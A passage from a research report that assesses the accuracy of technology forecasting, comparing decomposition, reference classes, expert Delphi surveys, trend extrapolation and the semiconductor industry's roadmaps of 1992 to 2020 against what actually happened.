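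There is less evidence on human forecasters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. One group's assistant was instructed to act like an expert forecaster and break hard problems into manageable ones, while another group's gave deliberately noisy advice. Both groups did better than a control group, but the difference between them was not significant. Even a significant difference would not have isolated the effect of breaking problems down, because the assistant was also told to act like an expert forecaster.

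In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people to forecast three events, such as whether the British prime minister Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a probability directly, then estimated how likely the move was to succeed if she made it and what chance of success she would want before trying. Nearly 64 per cent of participants gave at least one direct forecast that conflicted with their own estimates of the parts. When the researchers asked for the direct forecast again after participants had estimated the parts, only 30 per cent changed their answers.

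Splitting also works only if the forecaster picks the right sub-questions. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked language models to name in advance the factual questions on which their repeated forecasts would disagree. The forecasts covered 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The models' lists overlapped with the actual points of disagreement less than a random shuffle of the same items would have. A sensible-looking list of sub-questions can therefore leave out the ones that matter, though the main tests used small models and human planners may do better.

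### Forecasting from similar cases

The main alternative to decomposition is reference-class forecasting, which starts from how long similar projects took. *Planning Fallacy*, an online essay, recommends ignoring whatever seems special about the current project or, better still, asking an experienced outsider. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60 to 80 per cent of software projects overran on effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30 to 40 per cent. A manager who planned 1,000 hours of work would therefore start from 1,300 or 1,400.

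Buehler and colleagues tested a mild form of this remedy on 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial. Students given no special instructions predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, which made almost no difference. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also described how they might finish this assignment at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, so the average bias disappeared. But their individual predictions were still off by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for the students given no special instructions.

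Some evidence suggests that considering similar cases can also improve accuracy. The two software teams that remembered close matches are one example. Green and Armstrong describe a formal version in which experts list similar past cases, rate how similar each one is, and use the outcome of the best match as the forecast. In their research on eight real conflicts, such as a hostile takeover bid, this method was 41 per cent more accurate than unaided judgment. When other researchers used a similar procedure to predict the box-office revenue of 19 films, its errors were less than half those of two statistical models. Neither test involved predicting dates. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, models scored best with the two prompts that included instructions to consider how often similar events had happened, but the gains were small and not statistically significant.

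Predictions based on past cases can also be wrong. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when another student would finish, the observers relied more on past experience than the students themselves did, and the finishing times they predicted were too late.

### From student assignments to roadmaps

Listing and estimating the parts of a roadmap most dependably produces a later date. This helps if the original date was too optimistic, as it usually is when people predict their own work. The experiments are much weaker evidence that the method reduces the errors that remain once the average bias is gone. Results were best when people knew the parts better than the whole, as the software teams did when they broke projects into familiar activities, and worst when the parts were as unfamiliar as the whole.

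All the tasks in these experiments were small compared with a technology programme. The theses took weeks or months, the larger software project took less than one person-year, and most of the people involved had done similar work before. An engineer scheduling the construction of another chip factory has roughly the same kind of experience to draw on. A scientist looking for an unknown mechanism cannot break the work into steps that nobody has discovered, and may find no similar past project.

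The student experiments also show how much a deadline can affect the finishing date. Buehler and colleagues randomly assigned deadlines for the tutorial. Students given one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those given two weeks finished after 9.1. The tutorial took only about an hour, so the finishing date depended mostly on when they chose to start. An industry can similarly move people and money to finish a step by a deadline if it already knows how to complete that step, but researchers don't have that control over when they will solve a problem with no known solution.

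## Large collections of past forecasts, scored

Researchers can't run a classroom experiment on forecasts that look 30 years ahead, so they have gone back to old reports and books, picked out the predictions that gave dates and checked what happened. This gives them hundreds of cases but no control over who forecast what. Each forecaster chose both a subject and a method, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

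### How the analysts worked

The Tauri Group, an American consultancy that later became Bryce, did the most systematic scoring. It carried out its first two studies for the US defence department. The first, published by Fye and colleagues, covered 310 technology forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). For a 2012 extension, the analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and determined the outcomes of 1,055.

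Mullins's follow-up for Open Philanthropy covered only forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, one of which contained no forecasts of its own. The analysts extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16, discarded eight as too vague, and looked for two independent sources for the outcome of each remaining forecast. They determined the outcomes of 435, sometimes from a single authoritative source. Only 128 of those were about technology. The others covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources.

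Checking the forecasts took a good deal of judgment, as only 22 per cent of the 435 needed no interpretation. In one from 1964, experts expected the military to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka, which dates from 1942, fits that description, so the analysts suspected they had misunderstood the forecast.

### Does accuracy fall with the horizon?

Both teams used the 30 per cent success window to score hits. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that the hit rate for Fye and colleagues' collection was 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 per cent for longer ones. Mullins found no such decline. The table compares her hit rates with the chance that a random guess would succeed, averaged over the horizons in each row.

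| Horizon | Hit rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 33% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 36% | 31% |

The hit rate is flat partly because the window widens with the horizon. The forecasters' advantage over Mullins's own baseline shrinks from 22 percentage points to five. That baseline is crude, but a wider window would be easier to hit under any reasonable baseline.

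The window can't explain the whole disagreement, because Fye and colleagues used the same one. The collections also differ in subject and range. Fye and colleagues scored only technology forecasts and, according to Kott and Perconti, removed those with horizons above 20 years as outliers. More than half of the forecasts in Mullins's collection had horizons that long, and many concerned population, which changes slowly. The drop to 14 per cent is therefore more relevant to dating a new technology, although it comes from one fairly small collection.

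### Methods that come from one document

Mullins's hit rates differ widely by method. Forecasts from quantitative trends, which extend a data series, were hits in 48 per cent of cases. The rate was 41 per cent for qualitative trends, where the forecaster describes a direction of change without quantifying it, 38 per cent for models and 30 per cent for scenarios. It was 16 per cent for "expert sourcing", which is close to what this report calls expert judgment. If the forecasts are otherwise comparable, the gap between quantitative trends and expert sourcing is far too large to be due to chance.

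The expert, qualitative and quantitative forecasts are not comparable. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts come from *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which Gordon and Helmer wrote in 1964 for RAND, an American research institute. They used the Delphi method, in which specialists answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. All 37 qualitative forecasts come from NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980–2000*. The quantitative forecasts come mainly from another NASA report, *Outlook for Space*, along with a United Nations (UN) projection of urban and rural population and a report on agriculture by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

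| Method | Document | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | NASA, *Outlook for Space* | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Quantitative trends | UN population projection | 17 of 40 (43%) |
| Quantitative trends | FAO agriculture report | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Qualitative trends | NASA, *A Forecast of Space Technology* | 15 of 37 (41%) |
| Expert sourcing | RAND study of 1964 | 10 of 60 (17%) |

Documents that used the same quantitative method range from 20 to 68 per cent, about as wide as the gap between the best and worst rows. The subjects also differ. RAND's experts predicted dates for developments such as general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases, while NASA's forecasters dealt partly with equipment that NASA intended to build. Muehlhauser quotes one NASA forecast of the data rate that the agency's relay satellites would reach by 2000. An agency with a budget and a design has an advantage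 over a panel guessing at the future of medicine, whichever method they use.

Mullins also concludes that every method beat a random guess, but her figures do not show this. Her test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, so the absence of that result does not mean the method was better. After she removed outliers, expert sourcing scored 17 per cent against 21 per cent for guessing, a difference small enough to be due to chance. RAND's experts seem to have done about as well as someone picking years at random, and the baseline probably does not overstate the accuracy of either.

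Among the 19 RAND expert forecasts with a usable timing error, events happened an average of 6.3 years earlier than forecast, although a few, like the bazooka, may have predated the forecast. Quantitative trends averaged 0.6 years later than forecast. Across the whole collection, and in Fye and colleagues' study, events that happened were about as likely to come early as late. Forecasters in general may therefore not share the optimism of students predicting when they will finish their own theses. However, the averages leave out everything that never arrived, and about two-thirds of the RAND forecasts have no figure for timing error.

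Mullins's category "government reports and roadmaps" groups forecasts by who published them, not by whether anyone had listed and dated the steps to a goal. It includes the UN population projection, the FAO report and the first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Adding up the documents in the category gives 113 hits from 310 forecasts, or 36 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the remaining documents. Because the category is so broad, this difference doesn't show whether roadmaps are more accurate than other forecasts.

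### Whether a technology arrives, and when

Experts seem much better at forecasting whether something will happen than when. Fye and colleagues found that events forecast by expert methods were the most likely to have occurred by the time of checking, while quantitative methods predicted dates most accurately. Specialists presumably know which projects are plausible and who is working on them, but they can't tell from that when the money will arrive or how long the last difficulty will take.

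Most of the encouraging results about long-range forecasting come from studies that addressed only the easier question. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts of military technology for about 2020 from sources published in the 1990s and in 2000. The sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an army project and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists rated the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, making 637 assessments on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled on a score.

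The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Kott and Perconti contrast the overall figure with the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons, but the two figures measure different things. Kott and Perconti counted a military technology as available if any developed country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental system in use by 2020. A sensor that appeared in 2001 scored the same as one that appeared in 2019, so the study does not measure timing errors.

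Some of its rules made the forecasts harder to get right. Kott and Perconti removed conditions, so that "possible, if sufficient progress is made" became an unconditional prediction. Other rules were more lenient. Their loosest measure counted a forecast as correct if it pointed to a field with significant advances and continuing research, and 89 per cent of the forecasts passed. A 1976 forecast of a fusion power plant by 1998 could pass that test today, as could many other forecasts that were wrong about what a planner needs to know.

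An older exercise shows the same difference between fields. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked eight technologists and futurists to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized" to "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades. About 45 per cent of all the forecasts met that standard, compared with about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication. Satellite broadcasts to home receivers were among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

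Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They did not clearly expect that many to come true, and the book disclaims any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, nevertheless thinks they did. Kahn and Wiener gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds of between one to five and five to one. If they considered each of the main 100 likelier than any of these, they gave each one a probability above 83 per cent. On that reading, they were grossly overconfident.

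### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest official record. Its government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, asking experts when hundreds of developments will occur over the next 30 years. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that later panels judged about 70 per cent of the developments in the first five surveys to have come true, fully or partly. The panels did not compare the expected years with the actual ones, because the actual year was often hard to determine.

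Most of that 70 per cent consists of partial successes. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully true after 20 years | Fully or partly true |
|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 64% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 84% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 71% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 71% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 68% |

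The fall from 28 to 10 per cent may partly reflect changes in the questions rather than a decline in skill. Topics that experts expected in the short term made up 24 per cent of the first survey and less than 2 per cent of the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often about the widespread use of a technology, which panels tended to score as partial. According to a summary by NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, the assessors of the first survey covered 530 of its 644 topics: those that experts had expected before 1991, plus those expected later that had come true. This selection also raised the first survey's score, because it included later successes but not later failures.

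A newer assessment, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and again found that about 70 per cent had come fully or partly true. This time the assessors deliberately included 147 topics from the fifth survey that an earlier panel had marked as unrealised.

Two individual topics are more informative about dates than these totals. Experts answering the sixth survey expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. In February 1997, just after they answered, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Yokoo points out that a Delphi survey reports the median answer, which can hide a minority who see a breakthrough coming.

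The other topic is a way to stop cancers from spreading. In 1992, experts expected a practical treatment in 2007, 15 years away. In the ninth survey, in the 2009 financial year, they expected scientists to establish the technique by 2023 and doctors to be using it generally by 2032. After 17 years of research, experts still expected even establishing the technique to take about 14 years. Sound forecasts would show this pattern if the chance of success each year stayed roughly constant, but so would forecasts from experts who never learn from their mistakes.

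These collections use such different standards that their scores need to appear with the question each one answers.

| Collection | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, beyond 10 years | Arrived near the forecast date | 14% |
| Mullins, technology forecasts only | Arrived near the forecast date | 37% |
| Albright | Judges rated it a good forecast that had come true | about 45% |
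| Yokoo | Existed at least partly when the panels checked | about 70% |
| Kott and Perconti | Existed by 2020, with credit for partial success | 76% |

### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation is an alternative to listing the steps or asking experts. A forecaster takes a measured series, such as cost per unit, extends it into the future, and reads off the year it crosses a chosen level. Albright thinks computing forecasts did so well because capabilities were already rising and costs falling steadily by 1967, so forecasters could extend those trends.

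In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) derived how fast errors should grow in forecasts that extrapolate past cost trends, and tested the result on historical costs for 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock with a permanent effect. Forecasts go wrong because future shocks accumulate and because the forecaster's estimate of the average fall, based on a limited number of past years, is slightly off. If the shocks are independent, with a standard deviation of *K*, and the forecaster has *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the error *t* years ahead is *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

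Suppose a cost falls by about 10 per cent a year, with *K* = 0.1 and 20 years of data. Ten years ahead, the standard deviation of the error is 0.1 × √15, or 0.39, so the actual cost will typically be within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast. Since the trend moves by about 0.1 a year, that error is equivalent to about 3.9 years of progress. Twenty years ahead, it is equivalent to about 6.3 years. The error grows more slowly than the horizon, so the chance of a hit with a 30 per cent window rises from roughly 56 per cent at 10 years to 66 per cent at 20. This could be another reason why Mullins found no decline at longer horizons.

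Predicted dates are much less reliable when progress is slow relative to its fluctuations. If the cost in the example fell by only 3 per cent a year, the same cost error at ten years would equal about 13 years of progress. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also tended to fluctuate more, so the advantage of fast-moving fields is smaller in practice than this suggests.

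To test the model, they made forecasts from successive past years, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what followed. Good and bad years tended to cluster, which made the errors larger than independent shocks would produce. Once they allowed for this and for how volatile each technology was, errors for very different technologies followed much the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore attach a tested error range to a trend, which hardly any of the old expert forecasts had.

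Meng and colleagues (2021) compared trend models with experts more directly in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took six energy technologies for which experts had earlier given probability ranges for future costs, used past data to produce model forecasts for the same technologies, and checked both against costs in 2019. The models did better overall, but both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because government policies and growing markets pushed costs down faster than before.

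This is the best evidence in favour of trends, because it compares both methods on the same quantities. It applies only where somebody has measured a quantity over time and the goal is a particular value of that quantity. There was no cost curve for stopping the spread of cancer, for example. Even with good data, a forecaster may know what a unit of computing power will cost in 20 years without knowing how many units a new application will need.

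### Which findings hold up

Muehlhauser looked for lessons in collections like these and concluded that he could learn little of value from them. Some forecasts were vaguely worded or lacked probabilities, and others were precise but almost impossible to check. In 1980, for example, one forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the analysts' two sources had no figures for that exact year. Few forecasters had much reason to be accurate, because hardly anyone planned to check their work. Collections seldom include a simple forecast for comparison, which would show how hard the questions were, and without random assignment nobody can tell which feature of a forecast made it accurate. He also questions how well results from one kind of forecasting apply to another.

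Because of these objections, Mullins's hit rates cannot be used to rank methods. The overall percentages also cannot be used as the odds that a new forecast will come true, because a collection with easier questions would have produced higher percentages.

The evidence for a difference between fields is stronger. Fye and colleagues, Albright, and Kott and Perconti used different forecasts, judges and definitions of success, and each found that forecasts about computing or information technology did best. In the Japanese panels, a high share of topics in information and communications was also fully realised. The questions in this field may have been easier, as Muehlhauser would point out. But whatever the reason, knowing that a field is easier to forecast helps in deciding how far to trust a date.

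The evidence also still supports a gap between predicting that a technology will arrive and predicting when, because the gap appears within Fye and colleagues' collection and doesn't depend on comparing separate studies. It still supports the advantage of trends over experts in forecasting costs with a measured history, although the direct comparison covers only six technologies in one sector.

These collections can't show whether roadmaps help, because nobody sorted the forecasts by whether they came from one. Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts do suggest that forecasters didn't need a roadmap to see where the field was going, since they date from 1967, about 25 years before the American chip industry drew up its first national roadmap. That roadmap may still have helped keep later progress on schedule.

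## The semiconductor roadmaps

Between 1992 and 2015, chipmakers published roadmaps that predicted, up to 15 years ahead, when each reduction in the size of a chip's features would arrive. Later editions recorded when manufacturers had achieved some of those reductions, so outsiders can compare the predicted dates with the actual ones. The dates for feature size were fairly accurate, and where the early ones were wrong, manufacturers had mostly made the reductions sooner than predicted. The roadmaps were much less accurate about clock speeds, larger wafers and new ways of printing circuits.

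### How the industry set its dates

The roadmaps mainly measured progress by the half-pitch of DRAM, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data. The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern of wires. When it shrinks to 0.7 times its former size, about twice as many circuits fit on the same area of silicon. Engineers call each of these steps a generation or node. Steady shrinking is the main reason for Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The law is named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who chaired the industry committee behind the 1992 roadmap.

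Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how that roadmap was written. Eleven working groups drafted chapters on subjects such as packaging and lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon, usually with light). About 200 people from companies, universities and government then met for three days in Texas to reconcile the drafts. The groups started from a table that continued historical trends, with a new generation every three years until 2007. They worked out what each field had to deliver to keep up, rather than estimating how long each step would take and adding up the times. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips, and gave lithography 35 per cent.

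For the 1994 edition, the planners assumed that Moore's law would continue for another 15 years, with complexity quadrupling every three years. Many experts doubted this, but there was no agreement on how to model a slowdown, so the planners left it out. They therefore set the dates by extrapolating the trend and worked out the detailed steps afterwards.

After a third edition in 1997, industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the Americans to produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), first published in 1999. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) explains that the tables used colours to show how confident the contributors were. White meant that manufacturers already had a solution and were improving it, and yellow that they knew of one but still had to develop it. Another marking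 covered temporary workarounds. Red meant that nobody knew a solution suitable for manufacturing, so a red cell was in effect a date for open-ended research. People in the industry called the red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The committee in charge warned that red figures were not targets and that the industry might never reach some of them, and it complained that readers tended to trust them like any other number.

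### The 1994 dates against production

The table compares the dates in the 1994 edition with those in ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), for which DRAM makers supplied their production dates. The last two rows rely on less direct evidence. ITRS's surveys date 90 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) to 2004, and the 2007 edition gives 65 nm for 2007.

| Half-pitch | Date in 1994 edition | Production | Timing error | 30% window either way |
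|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 | 1995 | 0 | 0.3 years |
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1998 | 0 | 1.2 years |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 2000 | −1 year | 2.1 years |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2002 | −2 years | 3.0 years |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 2003 or 2004 | −4 or −3 years | 3.9 years |
| 70 nm | 2010 | 2006 or 2007 | −4 or −3 years | 4.8 years |

With the usual window, five of the six dates are hits, and the sixth is a hit or a very narrow miss. With a 10 per cent window, only the first two are hits. The errors grow because the planners assumed each generation would take three years and the industry took about two, so from 1998 each generation arrived a further year ahead of plan.

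The industry may have been further ahead than the table suggests, because the milestone became stricter. The 1994 dates refer to the first shipment of a DRAM chip. By 2003, the ITRS counted a generation as in production only when a factory shipped 10,000 chips a month, customers had approved the product and a second company had followed within three months. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) reported that products with 250 nm features were already shipping that year, a year before the date in the table.

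Frequent revision didn't always improve the forecasts. The 1994 edition gave 2004 as the date for the 130 nm generation, the 1997 edition gave 2003, and the 1999 edition correctly gave 2002. The committee then moved the date to 2001 in a 2000 update, also called *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, because the industry seemed to be speeding up. The industry had sped up, but the committee had dated previous generations from early reports that ran about a year ahead of full production.

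MicroTech 2000, an older plan, set openly ambitious dates. It came out of a 1991 workshop, held by a US government advisory committee, on whether American chipmakers could get a generation ahead of the expected schedule. The plan called for 350 nm in 1993, 250 nm in 1996, 180 nm in 1998 and 120 nm in 2000. DRAM makers reached the first three sizes two years late, and reached 130 nm, the closest size to the plan's 120 nm, in 2002. Part of the gap arises because the plan's dates were for samples and early production rather than high-volume production. For the generation planned for 2000, the target was two years too early and the 1994 forecast was two years too late, so they differed by four years even though the same industry set both.

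### Longer horizons

The 2003 edition was more cautious. Although the industry had been on a two-year cycle, the committee expected a return to three years per generation, with 90 nm in 2004, 45 nm in 2010 and 22 nm in 2016. The 2004 date was correct. That September, Samsung announced what it called the *Industry's first mass production of DRAM in 90nm technology* (2004). It announced mass production of "40-nanometre-class" DRAM in July 2009 and of 20 nm DRAM in March 2014. On that evidence, the timing errors were about −1 year at a horizon of seven years and −2 years at a horizon of 13, both well within the window. They may have been closer to zero, since ITRS's definition requires a second producer and a company's label is only a rough guide to half-pitch.

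The result depends on which product is measured. The 2003 edition tied each generation to the chip with the smallest half-pitch, which was then DRAM. Flash memory, which keeps data without power, later reached a smaller half-pitch than DRAM. Draft slides for a later edition (Allan, 2010) put flash at 32 nm in 2010, a size the committee had expected the leading product to reach in 2013.

### Clock speeds, wafers and lithography

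Other forecasts in the same documents were badly wrong. The table compares three of them, from the 1997 edition, with what happened in ordinary commercial production.

| Forecast in 1997 edition | Date | Outcome | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors with a 10 GHz local clock | 2012 | not reached by 2026 | at least +14 years |
| Wafers 450 mm across | 2009 | not in use by 2026 | at least +17 years |
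| A possible successor to optical lithography | about 2006 | extreme ultraviolet, 2018–19 | about +12 years |

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, had risen quickly for years and looked as predictable as feature size. Kahng, in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013), explains that designers had raised it partly by making transistors faster and partly by doing less work in each cycle. By 2001 they had almost exhausted the second method, so the planners limited projected growth to the 17 per cent a year they expected from faster transistors alone. Even with that limit, the 2001 edition projected 6.7 GHz for 2007 (Kahng, *ITRS-2001 Overview*, 2002), but in 2007 the committee put the figure at 4.7 GHz.

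Heat was the main obstacle, because a faster clock uses more power and computer makers could remove only so much heat from a chip. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), power had become the limiting constraint on the performance of a single processor, and manufacturers responded by putting several slower processors on one chip. In 2007 the ITRS committee cut projected growth in clock speed from about 17 to 8 per cent a year. The old rate would have implied about 50 GHz by 2022. The new rate still implied 14.3 GHz, while the fastest desktop processors sold that year ran below 6 GHz.

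Kahng describes a further cut to 4 per cent and explains why the planners hadn't chosen zero in 2007. They could already see that the speeds of real products were levelling off, but they feared that projecting no increase would stall work on transistors that other products needed, so the 8 per cent was partly a target.

The 10 GHz miss also depends on the choice of row in the table. The 10 GHz figure is for the local clock, the fastest signal within a small part of the chip. The 1997 edition had a separate figure for signals that cross the whole chip. That figure was 3 GHz in 2012, close to the speed of many processors that year.

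Larger wafers let a factory make more chips in one pass. The 1992 roadmap allowed for 400 mm wafers by 1998, but two years later the industry had settled on 300 mm as the next size. The planners expected 450 mm wafers in 2009, then in 2012, and then, in the 2007 edition, between 2012 and 2016. The committee knew the date was slipping because toolmakers needed early versions of their machines by 2009 for production in 2012, and no major supplier had announced even a prototype for 2012. Factories using 300 mm wafers already had to cost $4 billion or more to achieve the promised savings, and the next size would probably need still larger factories, which few companies could afford. Toolmakers therefore had good reason to wait until they knew who would buy their machines. Chipmakers and suppliers eventually shelved the move to 450 mm.

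The planners expected lithography with 193 nm ultraviolet light to reach its physical limits much sooner than it did. The 1997 edition warned that this would happen as features approached 100 nm. The possible successors included extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), X-rays, electron beams and ion beams, and the planners thought one of these might compete at the 100 nm generation, which they dated to 2006. Instead, engineers kept using 193 nm light for features far smaller than 100 nm by putting water between the lens and the wafer and printing dense patterns in several passes. EUV entered volume production only in 2018 and 2019.

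New insulators for the wiring also fell short. Engineers wanted materials with a low dielectric constant, known as low-k, so that signals in neighbouring wires would interfere less and travel faster. A chart in the 1997 edition used an assumed constant of 2.0, half that of silicon dioxide, for generations down to 100 nm. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) includes a sketch of a 100 nm chip with copper wires separated by polyimide, a plastic. Copper wires arrived, but most manufacturers insulated them with silicon dioxide with added carbon, whose constant was nearer 3 than 2 when they passed 100 nm. Because the constant fell gradually, it's hard to assign a year to this miss.

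### Why density was predictable when its components were not

Half-pitch was easier to forecast because engineers could reduce it in several ways, and the forecast didn't depend on which one worked. For example, at workshops in 1987 and 1988, planners for Sematech, the research consortium, considered X-ray lithography for the 350 nm generation and did not foresee that manufacturers could print it by extending the existing optical method. The industry chose the optical method only in 1994, a year before production began. A forecast of X-ray lithography for 1995 would have been wrong, but the 350 nm generation arrived on the roadmap's date.

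The pattern continued at smaller sizes. Spencer told an audience in the mid-1990s that the right lithography for 180 nm was unclear, and that for 130 nm was even less clear. Both generations came early, as one would expect when several technologies were being developed and only one had to work. A roadmap can therefore meet its dates despite unsolved problems if engineers can fall back on a technology that already works.

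A forecast for memory capacity also came true through substitution. The 1994 edition forecast 64-gigabit chips for 2010, in a row that covered both DRAM and flash. Flash makers met the date, partly by storing more than one bit in each cell, but DRAM makers missed it by a wide margin. By 2007 the ITRS committee expected DRAM of that capacity to reach production in 2022, and Samsung didn't announce even a 32-gigabit DRAM chip until 2023. The roadmap was right about DRAM's line width but wrong about how many bits a DRAM chip would hold, because that also depended on the design of the memory cell and on how large a chip customers would pay for.

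Clock speed had also risen steadily for a long time, and engineers could raise it in more than one way, but every way eventually met the same limit on heat. Chip designers could still improve performance by adding processors, and customers accepted this as a substitute, so the industry had little reason to keep forcing the clock speed up. A measured trend therefore makes a good forecast only if no common obstacle blocks all the ways of continuing it. The 1997 planners did not anticipate the heat limit. When they discussed the difficulty of making very fast chips, they focused on how long signals take to travel and on getting signals off the chip.

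### Did the roadmap make its own dates come true?

Many people in the industry thought the roadmap helped bring about the progress it predicted. In 2007 the ITRS committee acknowledged that people sometimes saw it as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and agreed that this was true to some extent, because companies compared their progress with it and it encouraged research. Spencer and Seidel report that Sematech used the American roadmap as its strategic plan and that the US government consulted it when setting research priorities.

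Suppliers had the most practical reason to follow the roadmap. They had to deliver trial versions of new machines and materials two to three years before production began, often without firm orders. A new generation also needed lenses, light-sensitive coatings, measuring equipment and much else at the same time, so production could not begin until the last of these was ready. If all the suppliers planned for the same year, fewer of them would finish early and have to wait for the others. The roadmap may have kept progress regular in this way even though its dates came from a trend.

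After 1998, production kept arriving ahead of the planned years, which suggests that firms were not simply working to the published dates. The 1997 planners wrote that leading companies used the figures as targets to beat, and that the roadmap would therefore be out of date within two to three years. They regarded this as a measure of its success. When companies compete this way, a published date is more like a deadline for the slowest competitor, and forecasters should expect the technology to arrive earlier.

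The same roadmap, which much the same companies supported throughout, also gave a date for larger, 450 mm wafers, but publishing the date did not produce them. A chipmaker that reached a smaller half-pitch before its rivals could immediately sell better or cheaper chips, whereas a toolmaker that built machines for 450 mm wafers before anyone else risked having no customers. The committee noted that 2012 might be the best date for the industry as a whole without being the best for individual companies. A shared date seems to help only when each firm already has a reason to act.

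How much the roadmap added is still unclear. Costs per component had fallen by about 30 per cent a year for nearly three decades before the mid-1990s, mostly without any national roadmap. The faster two-year cycle began soon after the first editions, but demand for chips was also growing very quickly, and the 1997 planners attributed the acceleration to that demand. No comparable chip industry went without a roadmap in those years, so the effects of the roadmap and of demand can't be separated. Someone who simply extended the long-running trend in 1994 would probably have produced nearly the same table of dates, since the planners produced theirs that way.

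### What a node measures

Scoring became harder as companies stopped measuring generations the same way. In 2003, makers of logic chips, such as processors, announced "90 nm" technology when the half-pitch of their metal wiring was 110 to 120 nm. The ITRS committee asked them and found that the label was an average of the half-pitch and the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. By the roadmap's measure, these companies had not reached 90 nm, but anyone who scored the roadmap from press releases would have recorded the generation as a year early.

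The committee had rounded the trend to 100 nm in 2003 and 70 nm in 2006. It then corrected the series to 90 nm in 2004 and 65 nm in 2007, but let some regions keep using the old one. It first tried to end the confusion by marking its own figures "hp" for half-pitch. By 2007 it had dropped the word "node" from the roadmap, though companies kept using it, and had asked for only the year of production at the head of each table.

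The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which replaced ITRS in 2016, lists the companies' labels alongside physical dimensions. Its 2020 edition scheduled the "3 nm" generation of logic chips for 2022 and the "2.1 nm" generation for 2025. Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC both began 3 nm production in 2022, and TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm generation in late 2025. Both dates have a timing error of zero, but they were set only two and five years ahead, when manufacturers had already announced much of what they intended to build. The labels are also easier to achieve than the old milestones, because a company can decide which of its products to call 2 nm and the label need not match any physical dimension. For the 3 nm generation, the roadmap projected that the tightest wires would be 24 nm apart, a half-pitch of 12 nm.

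## The Human Genome Project's five-year plans

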